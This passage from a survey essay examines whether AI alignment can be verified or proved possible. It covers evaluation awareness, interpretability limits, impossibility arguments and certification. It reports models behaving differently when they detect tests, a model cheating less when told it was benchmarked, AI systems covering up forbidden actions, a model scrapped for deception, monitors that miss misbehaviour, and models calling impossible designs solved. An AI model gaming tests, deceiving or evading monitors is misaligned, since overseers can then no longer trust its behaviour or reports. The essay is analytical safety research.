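independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts are worth about 2,900, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000. Kaur warns that this is an approximation, but correlation always makes a clean result less informative.

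The test inputs must also resemble real ones. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice only in Welsh and all the tests are in English, even a million clean tests would put no limit on how often it harms Welsh speakers. The match doesn't have to be exact. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit would be 30 in 10,000. No such multiple exists for Welsh, because it never appears in the tests.

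Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real conversations. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. The difference is partly deliberate, since the tests imitate attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Attackers also search for prompts that work and share them, so a low failure rate among ordinary users gives little protection against attacks.

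Passing a test also tells us only about the version that was tested. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that a language model can pass all standard tests of its outputs and then become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking update.

### Different norms, same behaviour

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Suppose one assistant follows the norm "never reveal private data" and another follows "never reveal private data when someone may be checking". They behave identically in every test that the second assistant recognises. Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this "normative indistinguishability" in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*.

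The paper's theorem assumes that the evaluator observes behaviour in only finitely many situations, that a model may respond to cues that it is being tested, and that two possible models behave identically in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. It concludes that these tests cannot distinguish the two models. The third assumption nearly states this conclusion, so the theorem adds little. The more important question is whether real training produces models that appear aligned in tests but behave differently elsewhere.

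One of Santos-Grueiro's two demonstrations is a simulation in which an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has blue guardrails in the tests but has them only half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava in both settings. Another takes a risky shortcut when it detects too few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the other 0.008 per cent. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the other 48 per cent. An agent can fail this way without intending to deceive if its behaviour depends on the guardrails.

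For the second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model on about 1,500 examples to print "refuse" when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and "comply" when they mentioned deployment. It did so perfectly on new prompts. Santos-Grueiro takes this as a reply to people who expect training to favour simpler models that behave the same everywhere. But the training rewarded the switch directly, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one, only that a model can learn it. The switch also usually failed when the instructions were reworded. The model then printed the correct label only 16 per cent of the time, and it printed "comply" in only one of the 1,440 cases meant to signal deployment.

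The fewer cues a system has for telling tests from real use, the less its failure rates in the two settings can differ. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on this difference based on how much information the cues carry. A simpler version is based on how well anyone could guess the setting from the cues. If the best possible guesser were right only 55 per cent of the time, the failure rates could differ by at most 10 percentage points. That limit would rule out the lava agent, but it is useless for rare failures. To guarantee a difference of at most 3 in 10,000, the guesser would have to be right no more than 50.015 per cent of the time.

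The theorem does not apply to an evaluator who also examines a model's internal activity, and Santos-Grueiro concludes that examining it is necessary. That conclusion goes a little too far, since the paper's own bound implies that more realistic tests would also help.

### How much test awareness changes

Test awareness can bias results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

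The evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose worsened them. Among these models, guessing wrong about a test's purpose seems to have been a bigger problem than faking good behaviour.

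*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, a change in the more worrying direction. Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The added line hinted at what the test measured, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's bare statement did not. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a test that Fable 5.2 recognised in this way would have understated its cheating rate almost fivefold.

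Developers do not always report the size of such effects. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts showed signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's report gives little or no indication of how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for better or worse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises other research which found that altering a model's test awareness changed its safety behaviour by amounts and in directions that varied from model to model. A standard correction is therefore unlikely to work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment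 because the model appeared to recognise the test.

After release, a developer can avoid artificial cues by reviewing a random sample of real conversations. If 10,000 independently chosen conversations contain no failures, the limit of 3 in 10,000 applies to the uses they came from. But the reviewers have to recognise failures, and any harm they find has already happened.

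## Can the inner workings of a neural network be fully explained?

Evaluators who don't trust a model's behaviour in tests can examine its inner workings. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can record every step of its arithmetic. In one sense this record fully explains each answer, but it may contain billions of multiplications, and a person would learn nothing from reading them. People who say that networks cannot be explained usually mean one of three claims: that no explanation is both exact and simple, that nobody could find such an explanation in a reasonable time, or that people could not understand it if they had it. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

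### Exact and simple at once

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls this unexplainability. His example is a network that approves or refuses loans using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and every weight would give an accurate but useless explanation. Reporting only the two most important facts would make it readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

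Some decisions do have a reason that is both short and accurate. Suppose the network adds up points and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. An applicant loses 10 points for unpaid debts, and the other 99 facts together can never add more than 8. "Refused because of unpaid debts" is then accurate, although it leaves out 99 facts. Yampolskiy claims only that *certain* decisions lack such a reason.

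To show that such decisions exist, he compares explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing information. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all and still tell them apart. The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings, most of which look random. Trained networks have a lot of structure, and researchers can often delete many of a network's connections with little effect on its answers. An explanation of one decision also doesn't have to reproduce the whole model.

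Yampolskiy adds that a system could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but that some of these would be worse. How much is lost depends on the task. A bank might accept slightly worse predictions in return for reasons it can give to customers.

In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy list unexplainability as unproved. The argument for it treats an explanation as a proof that the decision is correct, and so relies on theorems about what formal systems cannot prove. A chess program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves, but few explanations are proofs. A doctor, for example, can explain a diagnosis without proving it. Brcic and Yampolskiy also object that the argument gives no standard for measuring accuracy.

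### What people could understand

Yampolskiy's companion claim, incomprehensibility, is that no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. He argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, while other possible minds have far more, so a human could never fully understand some of those minds. He also predicts that nobody could understand a concept requiring an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored that high.

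The argument about states shows that nobody can hold a complete copy of a much larger mind in their head, but people seldom understand things by copying them. A team of engineers can explain why an airliner crashed even though none of them can picture all its parts at once. The argument about IQ is weaker still, because an IQ score compares people with one another and does not measure how hard an idea is. People can also use notation, computers and teamwork to handle ideas that would be too hard for them alone.

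The survey marks this claim as unproved too, because it vaguely treats understanding as checking a proof. It lists one proved version, by Arthur Charlesworth, which defines comprehension as the ability to produce correct proofs about software. That theorem rules out complete self-comprehension in this strict sense, but it does not show that people cannot understand a particular network well enough to predict it.

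A more practical worry is that an AI could give an explanation that people understand but is false. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could tailor believable lies to each listener. Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof that someone who sees only decisions and simplified explanations cannot tell a true explanation from a false one that fits the decisions equally well. For example, a lender's system could reject applicants because of their address but give their debts as the reason. But an auditor who suspects this can resubmit an application with a different address and see whether the decision changes.

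### Many explanations of one small network

Mechanistic interpretability uses a network's weights and activity to try to work out the algorithm it runs. Even experiments on the network's internal parts may leave more than one possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of a mechanistic explanation make it identifiable, meaning that only one explanation can pass them.

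Researchers trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so a computer could try every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. The researchers then followed two common strategies for explaining it.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. In this network, 85 different circuits computed "exclusive or" perfectly on their own. For each circuit, the team listed the logical operations that its units could be performing, such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

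The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that carry out its steps. For example, "exclusive or" can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". To test a match, researchers replace a unit's activity with its activity on some other input and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

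As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had just one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These results refute the assumption that an explanation must be the only correct one if it passes the usual tests, but they don't show that the network has no explanation. The test for circuits was also lenient, since a circuit only had to work after the team removed everything else. Many cars have two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop the car. A mechanic who finds one of them has found a real way the car stops, but would be wrong to call it the only one.

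Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or justify leaving it out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because an explanation with one extra unit is not obviously wrong. They also ask whether uniqueness matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Having two explanations of a chatbot could be just as harmless, unless they lead to different predictions about what it will do in a new situation or after someone edits it.

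It is unclear how far the result extends to language models. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, so language models might also have fewer because they learn an enormous number of tasks. However, the decline stopped being statistically significant after four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toy models, but reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

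### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even a modest network has too many possible circuits for anyone to try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this search. They found that deciding whether a network contains a circuit below a certain size that gives the same answer as the whole network on a particular input is NP-hard, as are many variants of this problem. Many remain hard even if the circuit is small or an approximate answer will do. If the circuit must match the network on every input, checking a candidate circuit is also hard in the worst case.

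Some less ambitious questions can be answered quickly. One is how to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which gives the right answer and contains at least one unit it needs to do so. If a researcher removes a network's units one by one, in any order, some removal must change the answer from right to wrong, because the full network gives the right answer and, we assume, an empty one does not. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal. A binary search can find such a point in about 20 tests for a million units, though the circuit may still contain many useless units.

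The hardness results are worst-case claims. Their proofs use networks built to encode difficult puzzles, and trained networks may be easier to analyse, although no theorem guarantees this. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers usually judge a network's components one at a time. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit that a small language model uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Methods like theirs can find a useful circuit without guaranteeing that it is the smallest or the only one. Adolfi's results imply that no fast method can give such a guarantee for every network, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. This is a good reason to doubt claims to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour, but not to stop looking for circuits.

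### When attribution is no better than guessing

Banks and hospitals often use a simpler kind of explanation, which gives each input a share of the credit for a decision. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two popular methods. Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that such methods can fail to beat random guessing at some common tasks, such as predicting how a small change to an input would affect the output or detecting that a model relies on an irrelevant feature.

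The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Here, a method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the model's average output. A method is linear if the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate shares. The possible models must also be varied enough, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

A model with one input shows why this happens. Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant with an income of £40,000 at 0.6, and the baseline, an income of £20,000, at 0.3. Completeness gives income a share of +0.3. The score may still be rising at £40,000, or may have peaked at £35,000 and begun to fall. The share is the same in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would raise the score. If a rule based on the share answers "yes" with probability p, it is right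 with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so in at least one case it is right no more than half the time.

Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs. Suppose a small wiggle is added to any model's response to income, and the wiggle is zero at both the baseline and the applicant's income. The wiggle gets no credit, so every share stays the same, but it can reverse the effect of a small pay rise.

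The theorem does not show how often real models have misleading wiggles, and a model that adds up weighted inputs has none. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. Running the model just once more, with a slightly higher income, would answer the applicant's question. Questions about many inputs at once take more runs, but the answers still come from the model's actual behaviour.

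### Arvan's argument from philosophy

The philosopher Marcus Arvan reached a much broader conclusion in the journal *AI & Society*, arguing that nobody can reliably work out which functions a language model has learned, and that reliable alignment is therefore provably impossible. He also made the case to general readers in a January 2025 Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, whose subtitle calls alignment "a buzzword, not a feasible safety goal". His argument relies on four well-known problems in philosophy.

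The first argument is underdetermination, which means that any finite set of observations fits infinitely many theories. This seriously limits what tests of a model's behaviour can show. But a network's weights, together with the software that runs it, determine its output for every input, so researchers don't have to guess the function from samples. They still have to find a short description of it that holds where it matters, and for some properties of some networks they can prove that such a description holds.

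In Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", something is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2030, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the riddle is why we should expect a new one found in 2030 to be green rather than blue. A model could likewise be helpful until some date and harmful afterwards, and Arvan stresses that people might find out too late. The model would need something in its weights that responds to the date. Finding every such trigger is hard in the worst case, so Arvan is right that nobody can promise to find them all. But the riddle does not show that such triggers are likely, or that a search for them would fail.

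Another premise is that observation depends on theory. A researcher who expects to find deception may interpret ambiguous activity as deception. Researchers can address this by making predictions that could fail. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe what individual units of a language model respond to, and then used the descriptions to write new text. Some of that text activated the units more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This would be very unlikely if the descriptions merely reflected someone's expectations.

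Finally, Arvan uses a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. They may have been following the rule "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about the person settles whether they meant addition or quus. If this is a problem for AI, it is equally a problem for humans. Safety also depends less on which rule a system *means* than on what it will do, which its weights and inputs determine.

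Each premise is partly true, but together they show only that nobody can be certain. The same reasoning would prove that nobody can build a reliable bridge, since infinitely many theories of steel fit the evidence and some of them predict that it will turn to dust tomorrow. AI may differ from steel because a capable model could have a motive to hide its faults. That is the most worrying part of Arvan's case, but it is a claim about what training produces, which philosophy alone cannot establish.

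### What interpretability teams do now

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had moved away from its original aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team has turned over the past year to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic uses them in its monitoring, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

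Lindsey's reasons for changing course are mostly about urgency. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. A team with these problems would have reason to change course even if it believed that a full explanation was possible but ten years away, so the change need not be an admission that full explanation is impossible.

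Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, cites a case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* where simply adjusting a model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. That two leading teams gave up the same goal is evidence that it is hard to reach with present methods, though neither team based its decision on a theorem.

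Other researchers have recently become more optimistic. Many people in the field had concluded that individual neurons were hopeless to study because each seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire found that most neurons in one of Alibaba's Qwen models have a single main role. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of the neuron activity they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

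Their colleague Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that only about 2 to 4 per cent of neuron roles in a related model remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. He calls his view a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single role. Even a perfect list of what every neuron does would not fully explain a model, because its behaviour depends on how the neurons work together. But this progress is a good reason not to assume that the difficulties of any one year are permanent.

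Partial explanations are already useful for some purposes. If investigators find that a model represents a task as a test, and that suppressing this representation changes what the model does, they have good evidence about one cause of its behaviour, even if they don't understand the rest of the model. Showing that a model has no hidden aim is much harder, because the aim could be in the part that nobody has explained.

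An imperfect monitor has a similar limitation. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations involve serious misbehaviour, and that a monitor of the model's internal activity catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would raise 10,089 alarms, of which only 90 would be correct. Reviewers could read just those conversations instead of the full million. But the monitor would still miss ten serious cases, and might miss more if later training moved the misbehaviour into activity it could not interpret.

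## What would follow if alignment were impossible, or only unprovable?

A developer who cannot fully explain a model, test it on every input or prove it safe still has to decide whether to release it. That decision involves four questions, and an impossibility result that settles one of them may leave the others open.

| Question | A result that bears on it | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
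| Can a safe system exist? | No way of combining people's rankings meets all of Arrow's conditions | Whether a system that breaks one of the conditions would be safe enough |
| Can people build one? | With limited feedback, stronger optimisation eventually stops helping | Whether stopping in time, or using other kinds of feedback, would be enough |
| Can they know that they have built one? | No program can decide for every program whether it is safe | Whether a particular system is safe, and whether someone can prove it |
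| How much assurance is enough? | None | The whole question, which depends on what people stand to gain and lose |

Most of the theorems concern whether people can know that a system is safe. These include Rice's theorem, the limits on finite testing and the theorem about feature attribution. They do not imply that safe systems don't exist. Pérez-Acle's theorem even relies on their existence, since it proves that some safe programs will never get approval.

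A comment on the forum post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* points out that developers need to verify only their own system, so a theorem ruling out verification would have to show that nobody can ever verify any aligned system. The commenter knew of no such result.

### An argument that safe systems cannot last

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that safe systems cannot exist in the long run. They consider AI that can maintain itself without human help, and conclude that it would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, even if it started out with good aims. Their argument has six steps:

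1. Such an AI consists of many parts that wear out, so it has to keep making new ones, and these vary.
2. Every part affects its surroundings in ways nobody intended. Some of these effects happen to help parts of that kind last longer or spread.
3. Those parts become more common, as in natural selection.
4. The AI cannot detect and correct all the effects. Tracking them would take extra machinery, which would have effects of its own.
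5. Machines need different conditions from people. Making computer chips, for example, involves temperatures that would kill anyone.
6. The uncorrected effects therefore add up to a world that suits machines and not people. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

An impossibility argument must show more than that control is incomplete, because all control is incomplete. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air. Ellen accepts that the real question is whether an AI could achieve at least as much control as it would need, but he does not measure either amount in his informal version of the argument.

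Critics reply that an AI that cared about people would notice this kind of selection and work against it. One reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough*, a post about Landry's argument, expects control to become easier as AI becomes more intelligent, because designing protections takes intelligence. The post's author answers that this objection disputes how large the uncorrected effects are, not whether they exist.

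The human body offers some evidence both for and against the claim that alignment is impossible. Cells mutate and compete, and the body usually keeps this in check for decades without tracking every molecule, but cancer shows that its defences can fail. Nobody knows whether an AI's defences would do better over centuries. Landry and Ellen have described a possible danger, but they have not proved that it is inevitable. Their argument also does not cover AI that still depends on people to make its chips and run its power stations.

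### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who build advanced AI. He writes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has done this for the control of advanced AI. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, an announcement of one of his books, gives his conclusion that nobody should develop advanced AI without proof that it can be controlled.

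Computer scientists do not always wait for proof that something is possible before trying to build it. Cryptographers spent years trying to build indistinguishability obfuscation before anyone knew whether it could be done. A proof that a controllable superintelligence could exist would also be of limited use, because a company would still not know whether its own system was controllable.

In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Yampolskiy and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, argue that companies should have to show that their products are safe before releasing them, and that "only probabilistic confidence" is not acceptable when the stakes are this high.

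The first part of this demand does not depend on any impossibility theorem. Drug companies and aircraft makers already have to meet a similar requirement, and it is sensible for dangerous AI too. The second part turns the requirement into a permanent ban, because Yampolskiy also argues that nobody could prove a system safe even if it was. If he is right, the lack of a proof is not evidence that a system is dangerous, since a safe system would lack one too. A permanent ban on superintelligence might still be wise, but the case for it has to be based on how likely and how bad a disaster would be.

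Yampolskiy himself sometimes offers a forecast rather than a theorem. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quotes him comparing guaranteed safety to a "perpetual safety device" that would stop every model from every company from ever making a big mistake, which he called "very unlikely". That forecast covers all models together, so it is weak evidence about whether one careful developer could succeed.

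### Whether a proof would change policy

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* imagines they had found that it would. In that case, governments could have guarded uranium and punished anyone who tried to enrich it. The post proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. Its author later explained that the proof should show that nobody can guarantee alignment at every level of intelligence, and agreed that a proof of the opposite should also win.

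One reply is that proving alignment impossible would probably not change much. On this view, people already know that uncontrolled advanced AI would be disastrous and that nobody knows how to control it, yet companies keep making their systems more powerful. A chief executive could respond to a theorem by saying that its assumptions did not apply to the company's system.

The reply is probably right. Every alignment theorem has assumptions that a company could dispute, often correctly. The physicists were also calculating what a bomb would do, whereas most alignment theorems concern what people can prove. Such a theorem would not stop a developer who was 99.9 per cent confident and thought that was enough. Another commenter notes that if governments insisted on a mathematical proof before any launch, people who want to stop dangerous AI would already have most of the policy they want, without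 needing to show that such a proof is impossible.

### Aiming for less than perfection

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* includes Stuart Russell's response. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report whose title means "It is impossible to fully align AI with human interests", gives a longer account.

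Russell's remarks were narrower than The Information's headline. According to InternetUA, he said it is impossible to build machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what they want. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving a system to run by itself. He mainly criticized what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed goal and it works out how to achieve it. A fixed goal can go wrong in the way King Midas's wish did, when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and his food and family did too.

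Russell does not conclude that safe AI is impossible. He has long proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want, like the robot in the off-switch game. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he describes provably beneficial AI as the only option.

Other researchers expect adequate alignment without a proof. In 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AI should be easier to control than people are, partly because developers can inspect and change every number in a network and repeat their experiments as often as they like. This is a claim about what training and testing will achieve, so the impossibility theorems do not refute it. The scrapped OpenAI model is mixed evidence for the claim, because training produced a deceptive model but tests caught it before release.

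### What aviation can teach

Russell wants governments to certify AI models as they certify aircraft. *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* ("Certify, don't slow down"; InternetUA, 2026) reports his view that a new aircraft should enter service only after it has passed every test, even if this takes more than a year. He was criticising *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes improving AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Russell objects that having more time does not ensure that anyone finishes the tests.

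Regulators certify aircraft without proof that they will never crash. For large airliners, they generally require that each type of failure that would destroy the aircraft happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years of non-stop flying without a failure. Engineers therefore calculate much of the risk. If an aircraft needs only one of two independent systems, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

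Airlines report faults after a plane enters service, and regulators can ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Similarly, regulators approve a drug after trials, often on a few thousand people, and can withdraw it if rare side effects appear later.

Parts of this approach would suit AI, but the calculation about independent systems often would not. Two copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake, so using one to check the other may add little safety. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than anyone understands a large neural network, and a model, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

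The most important difference concerns failures that nobody can correct. A developer can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but if an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could withdraw it and learn from the accident. The evidence for its safety would have to be good enough the first time. Evidence that satisfies a regulator may not be, since the 737 MAX was certified before its first crash.

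### Safety as continuing work

Großmann claims that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody can guarantee it in open-ended use, and that even aligned systems could harm society. The last claim does not depend on any impossibility theorem. For instance, a small group of hackers might give up on an unfamiliar computer system, but succeed if an aligned AI answers a series of permissible questions about how the system works. AI agents could also submit so many reasonable comments to a public consultation that nobody could read them all.

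He concludes that safety is a continuous process of managing risk, not a property that can be verified once. Developers and institutions should keep monitoring how AI affects society, restrict some uses and hold those who deploy AI responsible for what it does. Waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures that people need now. This is good advice whether or not alignment is possible.

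Repeated work can also make safety last longer than pessimists expect. Yampolskiy argues that every security system eventually fails, which is true if the risk stays the same. A 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each year adds up to about 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. But if the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk over all future time is less than 2 per cent. Lasting safety depends on how quickly people can reduce the risk, and Yampolskiy's general claim does not establish that.

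Continuous management works less well for a disaster that people cannot survive or reverse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment, and Großmann criticises it for treating alignment as a problem with a final solution. He has a point, but a government could give up the idea of a final solution and still demand strong evidence before anyone builds a system that could escape control.

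### The costs of being wrong

People who wrongly believe that alignment is impossible may abandon useful research. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "impossible" can mean a mathematical proof or just "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky admitted that he had always used it in the second sense. A company can also use the same mistake to excuse neglect, for example by skipping safety tests because no test can prove that its model is safe.

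Believing that alignment is impossible can also lead people to oppose safety work altogether. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* calls for a global pause on developing the most advanced models. Yampolskiy told its author that research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1 per cent to perhaps 2 per cent. If failure killed all eight billion people, that extra percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. The article's author thought the starting chance was more like one in a trillion, in which case doubling it would achieve almost nothing.

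Dismissing a true impossibility also does harm. A company might spend years trying to build a checker that always correctly judges whether an agent is safe, as inventors once spent years on perpetual motion machines. It would be worse if the company sold a checker that it wrongly believed to be perfect, because customers might trust certified agents with their bank accounts or power stations.

In 2023, OpenAI committed 20 per cent of its computing power to solving alignment within four years. Hunt and Yampolskiy thought this was a dead end, but said they would have supported a company that stopped building more powerful language models and spent all its computing power on aligning systems with limited capabilities. They therefore took impossibility as a reason to redirect research rather than end it.

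Since both mistakes are harmful, it makes sense to spend some money finding out which results are true, and this need not cost much. *Limits to Control Workshop* announced a three-day meeting in June 2025 to map what people can and cannot control about AI, with Yampolskiy, Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg among the participants. Some precautions are useful whether or not anyone could prove an agent safe. Limiting its access to bank accounts, for instance, reduces the damage it can do.

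To decide how much assurance is enough, people need to state the evidence and the stakes separately. Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is not, and that p is the probability that it is unsafe. If waiting for more evidence is not an option, releasing it is worthwhile on average only if

p < B / (B + L).

Two advisers could agree that there is a 1 per cent chance that a system is unsafe and still disagree about whether to release it. One thinks a disaster would be 10 times as bad as success would be good, so she would accept a risk of up to 9 per cent and recommends release. The other thinks a disaster would be 10,000 times as bad, so he would accept a risk of only about 0.01 per cent and recommends against release.

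If one person says "it's safe" and another says "alignment is impossible", nobody could tell that they agree about the evidence and both put the risk of disaster at 1 per cent. If both instead gave their estimates of the risk and the loss, a government that accepted the 1 per cent figure could concentrate on how bad a disaster would be. A new theorem or test result might change the risk estimate, but it should not change the size of the possible loss. A larger loss is a reason to demand stronger evidence before release.

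## Do AI assistants overstate or understate what research shows?

Many people now learn about theorems from AI assistants, meaning models that answer research questions or do research themselves as agents. An assistant overstates a theorem if it says the theorem rules out more than the proof and premises support, and understates it if it says the theorem rules out less. No published study seems to measure how often assistants do either with impossibility results about alignment. The indirect evidence comes from engineering problems, medical summaries, competition mathematics and data analysis. In these fields, models have exaggerated findings more often than they have played them down, but what they report also depends a lot on what the user seems to want.

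### Designs that cannot exist

The nearest thing to a direct test is Yang and Wang (2026), *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. They gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks. The load on the beam or the speed of the disk was either below or above the point of failure, by a little or a lot. Above that point, at least one of the requested quantities does not exist, so the right answer is "cannot solve". The table gives the results for six of the models.

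| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Possible designs wrongly rejected (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

GPT-6 Luna wrongly rejected almost half of the sound designs as impossible. The last three models in the table made the opposite mistake with beams. They accepted beams that carried 10 or 30 per cent too much, even though their typical error was at most 0.014 per cent when Yang and Wang asked for the limit alone.

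Yang and Wang sorted 74 of these three models' wrong answers into three groups. In 27, the model noted that the design was past its limit but still reported the problem as solved. In another 29, the numbers fitted a different design, such as a beam with a stronger section at its middle support. The other 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit. But when asked only whether a new design could bear its load, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible beam without rejecting any possible ones.

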